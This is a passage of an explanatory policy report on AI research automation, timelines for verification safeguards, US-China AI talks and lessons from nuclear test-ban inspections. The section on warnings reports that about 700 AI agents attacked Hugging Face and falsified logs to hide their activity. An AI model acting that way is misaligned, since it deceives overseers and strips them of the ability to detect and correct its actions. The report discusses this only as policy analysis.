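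The institute also required that the AI outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. An AI system might be excellent at AI research for years before it was that good at law, teaching and accountancy. So even if the experts are right about 2050, AI research could be automated much earlier, and their date probably makes the deadline for safeguards look later than it is. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

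Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI already does some of their research and development. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

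It is easy to overestimate how much these percentages speed up research. If AI does a share $a$ of the work instantly, and people take as long as before over the rest, research becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times faster. If Claude's 26% took no time at all, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times faster. At 80% it would be five times faster, and at 95% twenty times. Researchers can shift their effort to the remaining tasks, so the real relationship is less rigid than this, but most of the acceleration would still come late. A government that waited until research was obviously speeding up might find that most of the automation had already happened.

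Some direct evidence also suggests that a self-sustaining speed-up hasn't begun. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This suggests that research judgement was still a bottleneck, though the study covered only two cases and companies have released better models since. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something similar in software generally. According to MIT Sloan, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

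Overall progress has been fast but fairly steady. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A self-sustaining speed-up should eventually make the index rise faster. The steady rise isn't conclusive evidence against one, because AI assistance might be cancelling out the growing difficulty of research. Amodei wrote in September that AI systems improving their successors "is starting to happen across the industry". This could be true even if the process can't yet sustain itself.

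### Comparing the two timetables

The next table assumes governments start serious work in January 2027. "Yes" means a safeguard would be ready before the date at the top of the column.

| Safeguard | Ready | OpenAI's target (March 2028) | AI Futures, earlier median (mid-2028) | AI Futures, later median (mid-2030) | Expert median for general AI (2050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and a register of the largest data centres (assuming one year) | Early 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
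| Plan A's monitoring equipment | 2028 to early 2029 | Only if quick | Only if quick | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty as fast as New START | Late 2028 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A separate security processor, fitted to existing chips | 2029 to early 2030 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring hardware that withstands a state | 2029 to early 2032 | No | No | Only if quick | Yes |
| The Oxford scheme for detailed rules | Early 2032 | No | No | No | Yes |
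| A treaty as slow as INF | Mid-2033 | No | No | No | Yes |

If the earlier forecasts are right, governments would have to rely mainly on measures that need no new technology. These might expose a company's project or a badly run state project, but would reveal little about what a determined government was doing inside its declared data centres. If the mid-2030 forecast is right, a fairly good system is possible, but to bring a treaty into force by then, governments would have to open talks by about October 2028 and negotiate as quickly as the United States and Russia did in 2009 and 2010. At the speed of the INF talks, they would have had to start in January 2024.

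A "yes" in the table also doesn't guarantee that a safeguard would be ready in time, because each forecast is a median. A safeguard that became ready just before the forecast date would still have about an even chance of being late. A safeguard marked "no" could still help, because it might take months or years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, and a secret project might be some way behind the leading companies. A monitoring system that arrived six months late could still catch such a project, though by then the project might have obtained a copy of a model that does AI research.

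AI might help to build the safeguards too. A system that can write most of a company's code could presumably also write monitoring software and look for faults in sensor designs. This would shorten some of the times in the table, but it would do less to speed up negotiations over who may enter military bases.

### Acting early or waiting for a warning

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and the public has come to depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

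AI fits the description well. It would be much easier to register 22 million H100-equivalents than 200 million, and to negotiate with a few leading companies than with a whole economy that runs on their products. But a government acting now has to guess which limits matter. MIRI calls its own training cap a gamble. In *Proving the Negative*, a comparison of AI with nuclear arms control, Daley (2026) defends training compute as something inspectors can measure in the near term, but expects it to become a worse guide to what AI systems can do. For example, reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, without a new training run.

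The case for waiting is that a bad rule might hold back useful medicine or protect the leading companies from competition. If the danger turned out to be small, governments would have gained sweeping powers over computing for nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that society usually learns to manage a technology by using it. A rule introduced after a clear warning would also have more public support, and the people writing it would know what they were trying to prevent.

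Waiting for a warning works only if it comes early enough. Suppose an unmistakable warning comes 18 months before AI can do research unaided. If the equipment takes two years to develop and another year to install, the safeguard will be 18 months late. Developing the equipment in advance isn't enough, because a treaty as fast as New START would still take 21 months, and installation would follow. But if officials had already tested the equipment together and drafted most of the text, they might finish the treaty in six months and the installation in twelve, just in time.

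It may also be unclear what counts as a warning, as with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. To people already worried about losing control of AI, this was close to the warning they had predicted. Others could point out that people discovered the attack and that society carried on as usual. No one had agreed beforehand what sort of incident should trigger a halt, so each side could interpret the attack to fit what it already believed.

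Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. On that principle, governments should prepare safeguards before they decide whether to use them. If fears about superintelligence prove exaggerated, a country will have wasted some money, but it can stop keeping a register of chips or remove a monitoring device. A country that never developed the device can't easily make up the lost years. MIRI's proposal for an "Off Switch" and the publication of Plan A both follow this reasoning. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, which favors whoever has a plausible plan ready.

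Safeguards prepared in advance could be abused. A government that could switch off dangerous AI projects could also switch off its critics' computers, and might be tempted to use the system for purposes nobody had agreed to. This seems a reason to limit who controls the switch, and to build the monitoring before the means of shutting anything down. It isn't a strong reason to do nothing, since governments that improvise controls in a crisis are unlikely to design good protections against abuse.

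### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI safety, but not about verification. They agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

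The announcement left most of the details open. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and a Chinese text that refers to "AI" instead. An agreement that used "super intelligence" in Trump's sense would not specifically address AI that outperforms the best human experts.

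Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested as triggers accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

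In a crisis over a suspected secret project, a government could use a channel of this kind to ask about unexplained activity before it considered sabotage, and the other government could offer an innocent explanation. But each government would be reporting on itself, and one that was running a secret project would probably not admit it.

The US also had modest aims for the next round. On 11 November its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to set up the incident channel and exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Testing standards might eventually help both countries recognise a dangerous model, but they apply only to models that somebody submits for testing.

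After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how a commander had reached a decision. It also covers only how armies use AI, so it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

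Officials had scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December neither government seemed to have published a result. Three days before the session, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a real step beyond exchanging views, but requirements tied to release would not cover a secret project that has no plans to release its system.

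Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade is likely to dominate. The United States has kept tightening its limits on chips, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to the advanced chips they had been renting in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. If he is right, export controls will for some time leave China with fewer chips to hide, but more of its chips will come from factories whose records no foreign inspector has seen.

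Experts differ on how much further the talks could go. Chris McGuire, the former American official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He argued that China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint less attractive. Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Both could be right, because many arms-control agreements have grown out of modest ones, but usually over decades.

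### Calls to slow down

Several people who build AI now say publicly that it is moving too fast. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for pacing AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, set out three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate how quickly it advances, and countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right".

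Alexandr Wang, who helped propose mutual assured AI malfunction and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

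These statements matter because MIRI considers a lack of political will the main obstacle to its treaty, and they make the danger harder to dismiss as something only outsiders worry about. But they don't yet amount to much restraint. A company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage, which may be why the executives have mostly endorsed the general idea and promised only the parts that put them at little disadvantage. Outside evaluators could make development safer without slowing it.

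President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American development. He told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the country "in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen he said that AI was almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need care, and that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

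Xi spoke more favourably about cooperation, saying on the same day that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But he did not offer to admit inspectors, and his position is easier to take because a country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown.

Trump's objection is that America could fall behind China, which verification is meant to address. If he could be confident that China had slowed down too, an agreement need not put America in second place. But he might still refuse to negotiate, because a body of inspectors with authority over American data centres would resemble the global governance his officials reject, and because America, as the leader, has more to lose than China from ending up level. His administration could more easily accept a treaty in which the two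 governments inspect each other directly, without a permanent international organisation.

### How inspections narrow an agreement

Even governments that want an agreement may leave out whatever is hardest to inspect. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recalls that they asked for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about the procedure and the treaty's wording.

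An example suggests why experts couldn't settle the argument over how many inspections to allow. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of which were secret tests. If inspectors always recognised a test, inspecting three tremors at random would give them a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and inspecting seven would give them a 53% chance. Seismologists could calculate those odds, but politicians had to decide whether a 27% risk of exposure was enough to deter cheating, and whether a higher risk was worth admitting more possible spies.

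The two countries gave up on the underground ban that summer and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries moved their programmes underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty.

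An AI agreement could narrow in the same way. Governments might agree to monitor commercial data centres but not military ones, or to limit training but not research. Such an agreement would be quicker to negotiate and might prevent many dangerous projects, but a state would know to put a secret project where the agreement didn't apply. The number of inspections could be just as contentious as in 1963. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 a year in each country. If a country had 500 buildings that could each hold 5,000 chips, 20 random inspections would have only a 4% chance of finding a particular hidden site.

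Daley thinks AI could make these disputes worse than they were over nuclear tests. A state that fears espionage will restrict what inspectors may see. The other side then has more reason to doubt that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that can detect a forbidden training run from power and network data might also work out how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a war. A government also has to consider what future systems might learn from the data it hands over today.

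Opponents can also exaggerate real weaknesses. During the test-ban debate, scientists found that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a huge underground cavity. This required the right geology and digging the cavity without anyone noticing. Critics of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard this would be. By treating every possible way to hide an AI project as fatal, opponents could likewise argue that no agreement is verifiable.

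Daley wants governments to design monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves its data centres. He would also have experts from both sides test each alleged weakness under conditions agreed in advance, then publish how likely an attempt to exploit it is to succeed, without explaining how to do it. This would make it harder to reopen the same technical argument whenever agreement seemed close, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

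He also considers a less ambitious agreement, in which each country would announce its large training runs and let the other monitor them, but could still train whatever it wanted. Governments might agree to this sooner because neither would have to stop. But it suits only countries that expect a small lead in AI to be temporary. A country that expects a permanent advantage from reaching superintelligence first has no reason to warn its rivals that it is close.

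Joint technical work can begin before the political questions are settled. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Test Ban's verification system. When political talks began in 1994, much of the technical argument was over, and diplomats finished the text in under three years. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, in which laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists examine what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. These rounds could start as separate national or unofficial exercises, before Trump and Xi agree on anything more.
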